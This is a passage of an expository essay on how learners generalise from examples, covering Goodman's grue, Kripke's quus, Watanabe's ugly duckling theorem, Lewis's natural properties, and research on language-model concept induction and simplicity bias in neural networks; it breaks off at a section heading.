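Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, looked inside language models that had read four words belonging to one concept, such as the names of four birds. They averaged the lists of numbers that represent each word on its own, then reweighted the features, using the same weights for every set of words. This predicted how the four words would change the model's internal state, reaching more than 80% of the best score possible for a method that ignores word order. Adjusting the weights to each set of words did not improve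 the predictions. The models thus seem to compare words with an average example, using features that earlier training has made important, without needing to search through a list of rules. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and the concepts were familiar, so larger models or newly invented concepts might give different results.

Language models have behaved less like people in the number game. Bazigaran and Sohn found that OpenAI's o1-mini rarely accepted any other number after one example. With more examples it followed mathematical rules, and it showed little of the gradual decline in acceptance that people show as numbers get further from the examples. Newer models have since replaced o1-mini and may behave differently.

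### Where the hypotheses come from

Tenenbaum's model explains how a learner gets from a set of hypotheses to a graded or rule-like answer, but he had to supply the hypotheses. He chose the two kinds based on earlier analyses of people's similarity judgments for the numbers 0 to 9, which had produced sets such as {2, 4, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. For the photographs, he built the hypotheses by clustering his participants' own similarity judgments. The model therefore starts from some facts about human similarity and can't fully explain them.

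Lepori and colleagues similarly object that researchers using Bayesian models in general usually list the relevant hypotheses by hand or write a grammar suited to the task. The list can make a large difference. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4o, and found that they mostly failed to narrow their answers as the number of examples increased. When the prompt included the numbers' mathematical properties, GPT-4o's answers became close to people's.

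If a language model proposes the hypotheses, researchers don't have to list them by hand. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on 250 rules that people had learned from examples, each for transforming lists of numbers. With only five proposals at a time, their model predicted which rules people would find difficult more accurately than an earlier program that searched through up to 500,000. This may well explain how people find a good hypothesis without considering thousands of bad ones. But the language model learned from human writing, so it has presumably absorbed many human preferences about which concepts are worth considering. It can propose "powers of two" before "powers of two except 4 and 32" because people have written about the first far more often. This doesn't explain why people came to prefer it.

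## How similarity and simplicity depend on description

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". Given a future date, such as the start of 2050, something is grue if someone observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. The word makes the odd hypothesis "all emeralds are grue" as short as the ordinary one, "all emeralds are green".

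Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because it is green and was examined before 2050. The same stones therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but emeralds first examined after 2050 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. The second hypothesis doesn't require any stone to change colour, because the emeralds found later would have been blue all along.

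According to Scorzato (2025) in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Goodman granted that nothing guarantees our predictions and asked why we treat one of these hypotheses as a legitimate conjecture and not the other. This differs from Hume's question of whether the past is any guide to the future.

The obvious complaint is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition. Goodman answered with a partner word. Something is *bleen* if someone observes it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define our words like this:

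- Something is green if someone observes it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.
- Something is blue if someone observes it before 2050 and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue.

For people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. Either pair of words can be defined from the other by adding a time clause, so we can't reject "grue" for having that clause unless we have already chosen "green" and "blue" as our basic words.

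The choice of description affects both accounts of generalisation. We say that a green emerald found in 2051 would be like the earlier ones, and a grue-speaker says the same of a blue one. Simplicity has the same problem if we measure it by length. Harman instead counts the steps from hypothesis to data. "All emeralds are green" leads in one step to "this emerald is green", but "all emeralds are grue" also leads in one step to "this emerald is grue". He breaks the tie by appealing to our interests. We want to know which things are green, and we can get that from the green hypothesis in fewer steps. He denies that this is wishful thinking, since our interests decide only which question we ask. That is probably a fair description of us, but a grue-speaker with different interests could defend her own choice in the same way.

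### Plus in a language of quus

The same construction works in arithmetic. Let *five* be the function that gives 5 for every pair of numbers, and let *quus-star* give 5 when both numbers are below 57 and give their sum otherwise.

| Function | Both numbers below 57 | Otherwise | 20 and 30 | 68 and 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plus | sum | sum | 50 | 125 |
| five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| quus | sum | 5 | 50 | 5 |
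| quus-star | 5 | sum | 5 | 125 |

In our language, quus is plus for small numbers and five for the rest. Now take a language whose basic words are "quus" and "quus-star". Its speakers have to define addition with a clause:

x plus y = x quus y if x and y are both below 57, and x quus-star y otherwise.

So quus is "addition with an exception" only if addition is already one of the basic words.

Harman uses a similar trick to shorten the 28-symbol formula that fits the same data as doubling. He defines an operator "$" by

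A $ B = A × B + (B−1)(B−3)(B−4)(B−9).

The formula then becomes F(X) = 2 $ X, which is as long as F(X) = 2 × X. In a language with "$" and no multiplication sign, doubling is the longer hypothesis. The extra product equals 0 $ B, so A × B has to be written as A $ B − 0 $ B, and doubling becomes F(X) = 2 $ X − 0 $ X. Harman says "$" feels unnatural to him because he has to translate it back into multiplication before he can calculate with it, which is a fact about how he calculates rather than about the two formulas.

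Plus and quus do differ in a way that renaming can't remove. With plus, (50 + 50) + 1 and 50 + (50 + 1) are both 101. With quus, the first grouping gives 5, because 100 is over the limit, and the second gives 101. A function is associative if the grouping never changes the answer. Plus and five are associative, but quus and quus-star are not. Someone could call plus simpler for this reason. But quus has tidy properties that plus lacks, such as never giving an answer above 112, so we would still have to explain why associativity should count for more.

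### Counting every property

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if all properties count equally, every pair of things is equally alike. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose the world contains only two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C. Treat each property as the class of things that have it. Each of the three birds is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes:

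{ }, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, B, C}.

Exactly two of these classes contain both swans, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Exactly two also contain A and C, and exactly two contain B and C, so every pair shares two properties. With n things in the world, a class that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

Pairs can differ in similarity only if some properties count for more than others. If {A, B} counts for 10 and every other class for 1, swans A and B share properties worth 11, and each shares properties worth 2 with duckling C. If {B, C} counts for 10 instead, swan B and the duckling are the most alike. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

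In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson (2022) restates the argument using the predicates that things satisfy, so that it doesn't depend on treating properties as classes. He points out that the problem arises even when the number of properties is finite, although philosophers often blame it on there being infinitely many. He keeps the idea that things resemble each other by sharing properties, and weights the properties by how natural or important they are.

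Counting only a few basic features still requires us to choose which features are basic. We could call a bird "matched" if it is either both white and long-necked or neither.

| Bird | White | Long-necked | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| White swan | yes | yes | yes |
| Black swan | no | yes | no |
| Yellow duckling | no | no | yes |

If the basic features are "white" and "long-necked", the duckling agrees with the black swan on one feature and with the white swan on none. If they are "matched" and "long-necked", it agrees with the white swan on one and with the black swan on none. Both descriptions carry the same information, since anyone who knows whether a bird is matched and whether it is long-necked can work out whether it is white.

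"Grue" has the same structure. Among things that are green or blue, the grue ones are either both green and observed before 2050, or neither. In a later paper, *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe presents a general theorem that covers both the grue emerald and the ugly duckling.

### Likeness in a stated respect

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), Goodman calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". If one shared property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties gives every pair the same score, by the argument about classes. So anyone who calls two things similar has to state in what respect. But saying that two suitcases are alike in weighing 20 kilos adds nothing to saying that both weigh 20 kilos.

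Judging overall similarity also requires weighting properties, and Goodman thinks the weights vary too much to support a theory. At an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and a passenger about its owner and destination. Or suppose one glass contains water, a second hydrochloric acid, and a third water with a drop of red vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person will group the first with the third.

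Goodman also applies the point to induction. He argues that the future will be like the past in some way, whatever happens. If the measurements so far lie on a straight line, any new point will resemble them, either because it lies on the same line or because it lies on some other curve that passes through them all. Goodman suspects that our habits of prediction shape our standards of similarity, rather than the reverse. If so, similarity could not explain those habits.

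Goodman makes an exception for laboratory measurements of qualities such as hue and pitch. The physical scale may still mislead, since middle C may sound more like the C above it than like a much nearer note. But if several methods of comparison produce nearly the same map of a quality, he accepts distance on the map as a standard measure of similarity under laboratory conditions. Shepard's psychological distances are measurements of this kind. A psychologist who measures them first and then uses them to predict how people generalise states in advance the respect in which things are similar, so Goodman's charge of emptiness doesn't apply. She still has to show that the distances hold outside the laboratory.

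### The invariance theorem

Defenders of description length have a standard reply to this relativity, which is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, take a program that makes U imitate V. If we put it in front of the shortest program that makes V print x, U will print x as well. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the imitating program. The same argument works with the machines exchanged, and c is the length of the longer imitating program, which doesn't depend on x.

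For long strings, c matters little. If c is 1,000 bits, it is 0.01 per cent of the length of a ten-million-bit string. But 1,000 bits is far more than the 27-bit difference between "add 2" and the rule of Wittgenstein's pupil in the small language used to compare them.

A second language, built from the first, can reverse their order. In the second language, the single bit 0 means the pupil's rule, and a 1 followed by any code from the first language means what that code meant there.

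| Rule | Bits in the old language | Bits in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| "Add 2" | 6 | 7 |
| "Add 2 up to 1000, then 4" | 33 | 1 |
| Any other rule of L bits | L | L + 1 |

These small languages are not universal, but switching between them still changes each rule's length by at most 32 bits. That is enough to move the prior odds from 134 million to 1 in favour of "add 2" to 64 to 1 against it. After the exercises up to 1000, a learner with the new language therefore expects 1004 with a probability of about 98%.

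If the teacher then writes 1002, this learner drops the pupil's rule and agrees with other learners from then on. Her odd language led her to make only one bad prediction. But someone could have built the language around a rule that changes at 2000 or at a million, and no finite set of examples would expose every such language.

It matters whether we choose the machines before the data or after. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge. If we start with one sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between its complexities can be arbitrarily large. He adds that for some sequences, the predictions of two versions of Solomonoff's predictor may never converge. The theorem is therefore little help when a learner has few examples and has to choose between short rules, which is when simplicity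 matters most.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, also calls this dependence the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, and describes a remedy from Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour short programs that can draw on all pre-existing information. This would make it harder to defend a language built around a strange rule that nobody had used before. But the pre-existing information must also be encoded for the program, so the remedy narrows the choice of description without removing it.

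### Entrenched words

Goodman calls "green" projectible, meaning fit for predictions about unexamined things, but as Quine remarks, that word names the problem without solving it. Goodman's solution appeals to the history of words. People have often used "green" to make such predictions but hardly ever "grue", so he calls "green" *entrenched*. He holds that we should prefer hypotheses with entrenched words when the evidence is otherwise equal.

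According to Harman, Goodman accepts that the earliest predictions were blind, because no words were entrenched yet. Harman also sees a danger that Goodman's theory is trivial. If we test it by how well it matches our past predictions, it may amount only to the claim that we have made predictions with the words we used to make them.

Scorzato asks how anyone would measure entrenchment, since this would require weighing an experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day against one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He also objects that an old theory patched with many exceptions would be more entrenched than a new, simple theory that fits the data better, although scientists would choose the new one.

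Kripke's sceptic could add that the historical record doesn't favour green over grue, since everything people have called "green" so far was also grue. Pigeons also generalise from one colour to another without having used any words. Entrenchment may explain why adults keep their existing vocabulary, but the first generalisations of a child or an animal must have another source.

### Convex regions and direct measurement

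The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that natural properties correspond to convex regions of a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size and time. A region is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. Suppose one dimension is the wavelength of a stone's colour and the other is the year someone first observes it. A green stone of 520 nanometres first seen in 2040 is grue, and so is a blue stone of 470 nanometres first seen in 2100. A stone of 510 nanometres first seen in 2052 lies one fifth of the way from the first stone to the second. It is green but first seen after the cutoff date, so it isn't grue, and the region for grue is therefore not convex.

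A grue-speaker can reply with her own space, in which one dimension runs from grue to bleen, so that grue is convex and green is not. Gärdenfors therefore needs independent evidence about which dimensions a person uses, perhaps from similarity judgments like those Shepard and others collected. With that evidence, his proposal could explain why people find "green" easier to learn than "grue", but the explanation would depend largely on the dimensions.

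Scorzato adopts the idea of convexity but restricts it to direct measurements. He begins by showing that any theory can be made to look simple if only logic limits how we may reformulate it. A scientist can define one quantity, Ξ, that equals zero exactly when all the laws of her theory hold, and then state the whole theory as Ξ = 0.

His remedy is to require that a theory list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and that each direct measurement give a value with a convex range of error. A thermometer reading may be 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose a laboratory measures a green emerald around the start of 2050, with a small uncertainty about the time. In terms of colour and time, the range of error is a single box. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the stone is grue if the observation fell before midnight and bleen if it fell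 after.

A grue-speaker could claim to have a detector that measures grue directly. Scorzato answers that she must either accept larger errors, which makes her theory less accurate, or postulate a new measurable quantity, which makes it longer. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent to it and let people measure the same quantities to the same precision. This definition usually rules out Ξ = 0 as a way to state the theory.

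Even long after 2050, missing records can make it hard to tell whether something is grue. A jeweller in 2080 can see that a heap of emeralds is green, but she can't tell which of them are grue unless somebody recorded when each stone was first seen.

This is the most promising of these replies for the empirical sciences, because it connects vocabulary to what instruments can do, which nobody can change by inventing a word. Scorzato says that it describes how scientists choose theories but does not explain why the theories they choose should be true. It also seems unlikely to help with quus, because people calculate sums instead of measuring them, and an exact calculation has no range of error to split.

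### The representation of one learner

The dependence on description is most damaging to a general theory, which has to cover pigeons, people and networks. A theorist who may choose a representation for each after seeing the answers can't be wrong, because any prior ranks hypotheses by their length in some code. One solution is to find a ranking that doesn't depend on vocabulary, which Lewis hoped natural properties would provide.

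We can explain how a particular learner generalises by studying its senses, memories and ways of calculating, without deciding whether green is simpler than grue in every possible language. Musat's theorem covers one kind of learner, transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If a function has Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest total size of the weights with which such a network can compute it approaches K/log₂K, in suitable units, as K grows. Training that penalises large weights therefore gives the network its own simplicity ordering. But the theorem holds only in the limit of large K, so this ordering may differ from description length for simple functions, and training may not find the network with the smallest weights.

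Suppose engineers train an image network on undated photographs of emeralds and other stones. Identical photographs taken in 2049 and 2051 give the network identical inputs, so it must give them the same label. Even if its trainers label the emeralds "grue", meaning green until 2050 and blue afterwards, the network will keep applying that label to green stones after 2050.

If the engineers add the date as an input, the network can represent both rules. Suppose the input is 0 before 2050 and 1 afterwards, and the weights attached to it start at zero. Gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to the input, which is 0 in every training example, so they stay at zero. After 2050 the network labels each photograph exactly as it would have before. If the engineers instead use 1 before 2050 and 0 afterwards, training changes these weights, and their contribution disappears when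 the input becomes 0, so some labels may change. The two codes carry the same information about the date, and an engineer can work out how their effects differ before the network sees any photographs from 2050.

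## Objective similarity and natural properties

Two electrons are alike in charge whether or not anyone has a word for charge. A green emerald found last year and a blue one first seen in 2051 are both grue, but few people would say this makes them alike. Perhaps, then, some similarities do not depend on our language or interests.

The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its best-known form in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which treats a property as the class of all the things, actual or merely possible, that have it. Any class counts, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Watanabe showed, by counting classes, why such properties can't explain resemblance. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as *natural*. Things that share a natural property objectively resemble one another,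 and natural properties are also the ones that matter to what things can cause.

Lewis expected fundamental physics to reveal which properties are perfectly natural, and he gave unit charge as an example. Other properties are natural to some degree. Being metallic comes fairly close, because every metallic thing has one of a close-knit family of more basic properties. Lewis doesn't settle what makes a property natural. A natural property might correspond to a universal, an entity wholly present in each thing that has it. Or it might be a basic fact that certain classes are natural, or that certain things resemble each other and not the rest.

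Natural properties also provide a fixed vocabulary for comparing the simplicity of theories. Without one, an invented term can make any theory look simple, as in Scorzato's Ξ = 0. Lewis would prevent this by comparing theories only when their basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, though he admits that nobody has worked out how to measure the simplicity of a statement.

### Choosing between interpretations

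Lewis also uses naturalness to explain what gives mental states their content. Interpreting someone means assigning beliefs and desires to their inner states in a way that fits the states' causes and the behaviour they lead to. For example, a state that round objects usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. But absurd interpretations can fit the same causes and behaviour just as well.

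Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines that Mary orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wants ordinary soup, or perhaps she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it. Her evidence and behaviour would be the same in either kind of world. We can therefore swap both the probabilities and the values that we attribute to her:

| Interpretation | Soup stays soup | Soup becomes a kangaroo when unobserved |
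|---|---|---|
| Sensible | probability 99.9%, value 10 | probability 0.1%, value 0 |
| Perverse | probability 0.1%, value 0 | probability 99.9%, value 10 |

The expected value of ordering is 9.99 under both interpretations, so both predict that she will order. Lewis shows that swaps of this kind always preserve the fit with behaviour. He concludes that an interpretation must also be charitable, in that it should attribute beliefs, desires and inductive biases that are reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. In his view, charity includes avoiding very unnatural contents. Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism* because natural properties seem to attract our words and thoughts.

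Kripke's "tabair", a table not at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair there, shows how the argument runs.

1. Some properties are objectively more natural than others.
2. The facts about a person's behaviour and inner states fit the interpretation that she is thinking of tables, but they also fit the interpretation that she is thinking of tabairs.
3. When two interpretations fit equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct.
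4. Being a table is more natural than being a tabair.
5. So she is thinking of tables.

The same steps, with addition and quaddition in place of tables and tabairs, give Lewis's reason for treating addition as the default interpretation.

Schwarz doubts that naturalness plays much of a role in step 2, even in Lewis's own theory. We already refuse to believe that Mary has a basic desire for a saucer of mud, although mud is hardly less natural than soup. He suggests that our everyday psychology could rule out the kangaroo in the same way, as another thing people don't believe in. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* also argues against the usual view that naturalness is central to that theory. Schwarz is probably right about soup. But there are infinitely many functions like quus, so a list of things people don't mean would need a general principle to cover them all.

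### Measuring naturalness by length

Step 4 requires a way to measure naturalness. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) interprets Lewis as saying that a property's naturalness depends on the length of its shortest definition in a special language. Apart from logical words such as "and" and "not", every word in this language stands for a perfectly natural property. A crude measure of a definition's length is the number of logical connectives it contains.

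Suppose the definition of a table takes t connectives, that of a chair c, and that of being at the base of the Eiffel Tower e. Defining a "tabair" as "a table and not at the tower, or a chair and at the tower" then takes t + c + 2e + 4 connectives. Unless tabairs have a shorter definition, tables are more natural. Growing up with "tabair" as a basic word doesn't change this result, because the special language has no such word.

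This brings simplicity back into the similarity account. Williams shows that the lengths for all the words in an interpretation add up, apart from a constant, to the complexity of stating the whole interpretation in the special language. Choosing the most natural meanings therefore amounts to choosing the simplest theory of what someone means. Unlike description length on a computer, this simplicity is supposed to depend on a language determined by the world itself.

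But nobody can write these definitions. Williams says he has no idea how to define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of microphysics. Without the definitions, we can't check that tables rank above tabairs, or above some slightly different class of objects that is easier to describe in terms of particles.

Williams considers three repairs. One is to accept perfectly natural properties in sciences such as biology and geology, which would shorten many definitions. But tables are artefacts, so their definition might still be hopelessly long.

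Another repair is to treat it as a basic fact that green is more natural than grue, without measuring any definitions. Gómez Sánchez objects to a related view, on which the naturalness of green is itself a fundamental truth, because that truth would involve green, which isn't a fundamental property. Williams raises a different problem, about combining the comparisons. Let interpretations A, B and C each assign meanings to three words, and rank the meanings by naturalness:

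| Word | Most natural | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | A | B | C |
| tree | B | C | A |
| human | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. We could have added up lengths of definition, but we can't add up comparisons that don't come with numbers.

The remaining option is to measure the length of definitions in a human language such as English, where "table" is already short. The ranking would then no longer be independent of us, and it would also give wrong results. If the French used "vert" for a range of colours slightly nearer to blue than the range English speakers call "green", an English-based measure would wrongly favour translating "vert" as "green".

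### Whether functions on numbers have naturalness

Lewis says that adding is not perfectly natural in the way unit charge is, and that quadding is not perfectly unnatural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* likewise lists addition as more natural than quus. But Lewis introduced natural properties to explain how things resemble each other and what they can cause, and numbers don't cause anything. Being related by addition gives 68, 57 and 125 no causal power that 68, 57 and 5 lack.

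A defender of Lewis can compare the definitions of addition and quaddition. We can define addition from zero and "the next number" with the rules x + 0 = x and x + next(y) = next(x + y). Quaddition seems to need more, including the numbers 57 and 5 and a way of comparing sizes. This ranks addition ahead of quaddition, as Lewis wants, if "the next number" belongs to the special language. But we can't learn from physics whether it does. Williams notes that Lewis already has to include words such as "not" and "every", which also don't stand for perfectly natural properties. So part of the vocabulary has to be chosen on some basis other than naturalness, and the ranking of arithmetical functions depends almost entirely on that part.

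Perhaps naturalness belongs to the activity of adding, whose instances Lewis describes as all alike. Physical quantities offer some support, since a 68-gram weight and a 57-gram weight together balance a 125-gram weight and not a 5-gram one. That seems to be the best case for an objective difference between plus and quus, but it doesn't rule out a function that departs from addition only for numbers larger than any quantity in the universe. To exclude that function, we would again have to appeal to the length of its definition.

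### Whether naturalness can overrule a speaker

Step 3 lets naturalness break ties, but Lewis also lets a very natural content make up for a worse fit. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, asks whether naturalness can ever overrule what well-informed and reflective speakers would say. "Gold" refers to the element, which is more natural than the mixed class of gold and fool's gold, and speakers who learn the chemistry agree that fool's gold isn't gold. Naturalness matters here because they already intended the word for a natural kind of stuff.

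If naturalness could override how speakers use a word, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Schwarz imagines someone introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Without anyone knowing it, the word might mean only "member of the Bush administration", because that class is far more natural. Both philosophers reject such meanings hidden from speakers, and they seem right.

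Chalmers still leaves naturalness a limited role when a speaker's dispositions are irrational or give no answer, and this is enough for Kripke's case. If someone's dispositions fit both a bad adder and a good quadder, the greater naturalness of addition could make her a bad adder. It could also settle what she means by "plus" for sums too long for her to finish.

Carla Merino-Rajme objected in 2015 that naturalness cannot guide anyone. A woman who answers 125 can't inspect the objective structure of the world to find out that addition is more natural than quaddition, so the fact that is supposed to determine what she means by "+" gives her no reason for her answer. Reiland agrees that Lewis's proposal fails Kripke's guidance condition, but thinks it may survive as a theory of mental content, because he holds that the condition doesn't apply there. The proposal would then explain how she can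 think about addition, but not how the meaning of "+" justifies her answer.

### Why natural properties and not some others

Even if the argument gives the right verdicts, we can ask why being fundamental should make a property easier to refer to. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, finds it odd that the meanings of ancient Roman words should depend on mass and charge, when no Roman knew which properties were fundamental. He imagines a rival theorist who measures all definitions in a language whose basic words stand for scrambled versions of the natural properties. A defender of Lewis can reply that a theory of reference only needs to give the right results, and that Lewis's theory does so better than its rivals.

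Shamik Dasgupta turned this worry into a general challenge in 2018. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, sets it out with invented words. "Shmatural" properties stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and "shmeference" favours shmatural properties as reference favours natural ones. Lewis can say that favouring natural properties is part of what reference is, but favouring shmatural ones is equally part of what shmeference is. The challenge is to explain why anyone should prefer reference to shmeference. Dasgupta agrees that we should make predictions with "green", but he denies that a believer in natural properties can explain why this is objectively better than using "grue". He is content with an explanation that starts from human beings, such as Goodman's appeal to entrenched words.

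Sider replies that a claim loses its objectivity only if it would change from true to false under another meaning that could do the same job and is just as natural. Whether an "appletini" is a martini is not an objective question, because we could have used "martini" either way, and neither meaning is more natural. But if Mars contained a single atom of lithium, "There is lithium on Mars" would be objectively true. It would be false if "lithium" meant "lithium-minus", defined as all lithium except that atom, but that meaning is much less natural. Sider considers "Scientists should look for laws in terms of natural properties" objective for the same reason. It would be false if "should" had a shmatural meaning, but that meaning would be less natural.

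Dasgupta could ask why naturalness should decide which meanings count. Sider accepts that his answer won't convince Dasgupta, or even someone undecided. He aims to show that people who already believe in natural properties can consistently resist the challenge. He succeeds, but step 1 remains an assumption.

### From objective likeness to a learner's answers

The argument is a theory of content, so it doesn't predict what a learner will do. Lewis warns against reading it as a psychological finding that people tend to think about natural properties. Suppose one pupil writes 1002 after 1000 and another writes 1004. The rule "add 2" is equally natural in both cases, so its naturalness can't explain why the pupils differ. To explain why a learner adopts one rule rather than another, naturalness would have to affect learners causally.

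Green stones reflect similar light, so they affect an eye in similar ways no matter when somebody first finds them. Grue stones have no such common effect. Since natural properties affect what things can cause, senses will probably respond to fairly natural properties more often than to properties like grue. But a natural property may have no effect on a particular learner. In *Reference Magnetism*, which rejects Lewis's solution, Azzouni (2017) remarks that the ancient Greeks could not refer to ultraviolet light, largely because they could not see it.

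In *Natural Kinds*, Quine suggested that natural selection has shaped our innate standard of similarity. Creatures whose sense of similarity leads them to bad predictions tend to die before they reproduce, so the survivors' standards should roughly match the groupings that matter in nature. This could explain why a newborn animal already generalises well about food and predators.

This evolutionary explanation is limited in two ways. Selection favours useful groupings, which need not be the most natural ones. Quine observed that colour dominates our innate sense of similarity but matters little in fundamental physics. Selection also acts only on cases that have already occurred. If some of our ancestors had been disposed to expect grue emeralds and others green ones, they would have made the same predictions so far, and selection could not have favoured either group for its predictions. The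 tendency to expect green emeralds after 2050 must instead come from the way evolution built our senses and brains.

### Whether different networks arrive at the same likenesses

Objective similarities in the world may shape what a network learns through the structure of its training data. Researchers can test this by checking whether networks with different designs and kinds of data come to treat the same things as similar.

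In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks are converging on a shared measure of similarity. They gave pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close neighbours in one were also close neighbours in the other. More capable language models matched the image networks better. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers left open whether this was strong or weak.

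*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, found that the usual measurements can score larger networks as more alike simply because of their size. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items. Image and language networks still agreed to a significant extent about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. This is a weaker result than a shared measure of similarity, because the similarity account needs distances to determine each example's weight.

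Networks can also share a standard that differs from ours, as Carstensen and colleagues' image networks did for very similar pictures.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they had found natural properties, because people chose what to photograph, wrote the captions, and decided which features of a scene to name. If most photographs of cows show grass, many networks may represent cows as similar to meadows, although being a cow does not involve grass. A better test would use unselected, unlabelled recordings from sensors unlike human eyes and ears. If networks trained on these recordings still grouped things as other networks do, human choices would be a less likely explanation, and there would be a stronger case that objective similarity influences how networks group things.

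## Simplicity bias measured in neural networks

Two trained networks may treat the same pictures as alike because of their design or because of the pictures people chose to train them on. Researchers can rule out the effect of the training data by studying untrained networks. They set a network's weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions turn up more often than complex ones, the design itself favours them. A *simplicity bias* is a learner's measured tendency to adopt hypotheses that score as simple on a stated measure.

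A very small network shows why random weights don't give random functions. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Let each w be −1, 0 or 1, and let b be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 settings, which divide very unevenly among the 16 possible functions:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| always "no" | 12 |
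| always "yes" | 12 |
| twelve others, such as "yes if x₁ is 1" and "yes if both are 1" | 1 each |
| "yes if exactly one is 1", and its opposite | 0 |

"Always no" is common because many different weights keep the total at or below zero, whereas "yes if both are 1" needs both weights at 1 and b at −1.5. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes a similar count for seven inputs, covering all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) settings. Larger networks have far too many settings to count, so researchers sample them.

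### A hundred million random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, sampled networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function is a string of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of these functions. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an *activation function*, here tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights from a bell curve centred on zero.

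They then scored the complexity of each function. Since no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, they used Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and builds a dictionary of the patterns in it. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. The score depends on the 128 answers, not the weights that produced them. It also depends on the order of the inputs, so the choice of representation still matters, although other measures gave similar results.

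When the bell curve had a standard deviation of 1, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's frequency. If P(f) is the share of random networks that compute f, and K(f) is the compression score, then roughly

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

The probability that a random network computes a given function roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity, as in the coin-tossing prior over programs. This similarity helps explain why, as Sterkenburg notes, researchers often bring up Solomonoff's predictor when they discuss deep learning. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit. The two effects cancel, so a random network was almost equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If all functions were equally likely, nearly every random network would compute a highly complex one.

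The frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common function is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common. Under this law, the most common of the 2¹²⁸ functions would account for about 1.1% of all draws. This is consistent with a function of complexity K having a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, because its rank from simplest to most complex is about 2ᴷ, and its probability is therefore about one divided by its rank. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the law holds widely and proves that efficient learning requires a prior of this kind. A much flatter prior leaves too many complex functions as candidates, while a much steeper one makes many target functions too hard to find.

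Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis had already found an exponential bias of this kind in work published in 2019. Their networks used a different activation function, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The researchers argued that if real data are also simple, the bias would help explain why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues, who include Valle-Pérez and Louis, say the weakness of this work was that nobody could change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have caused their success.

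### Weakening the bias

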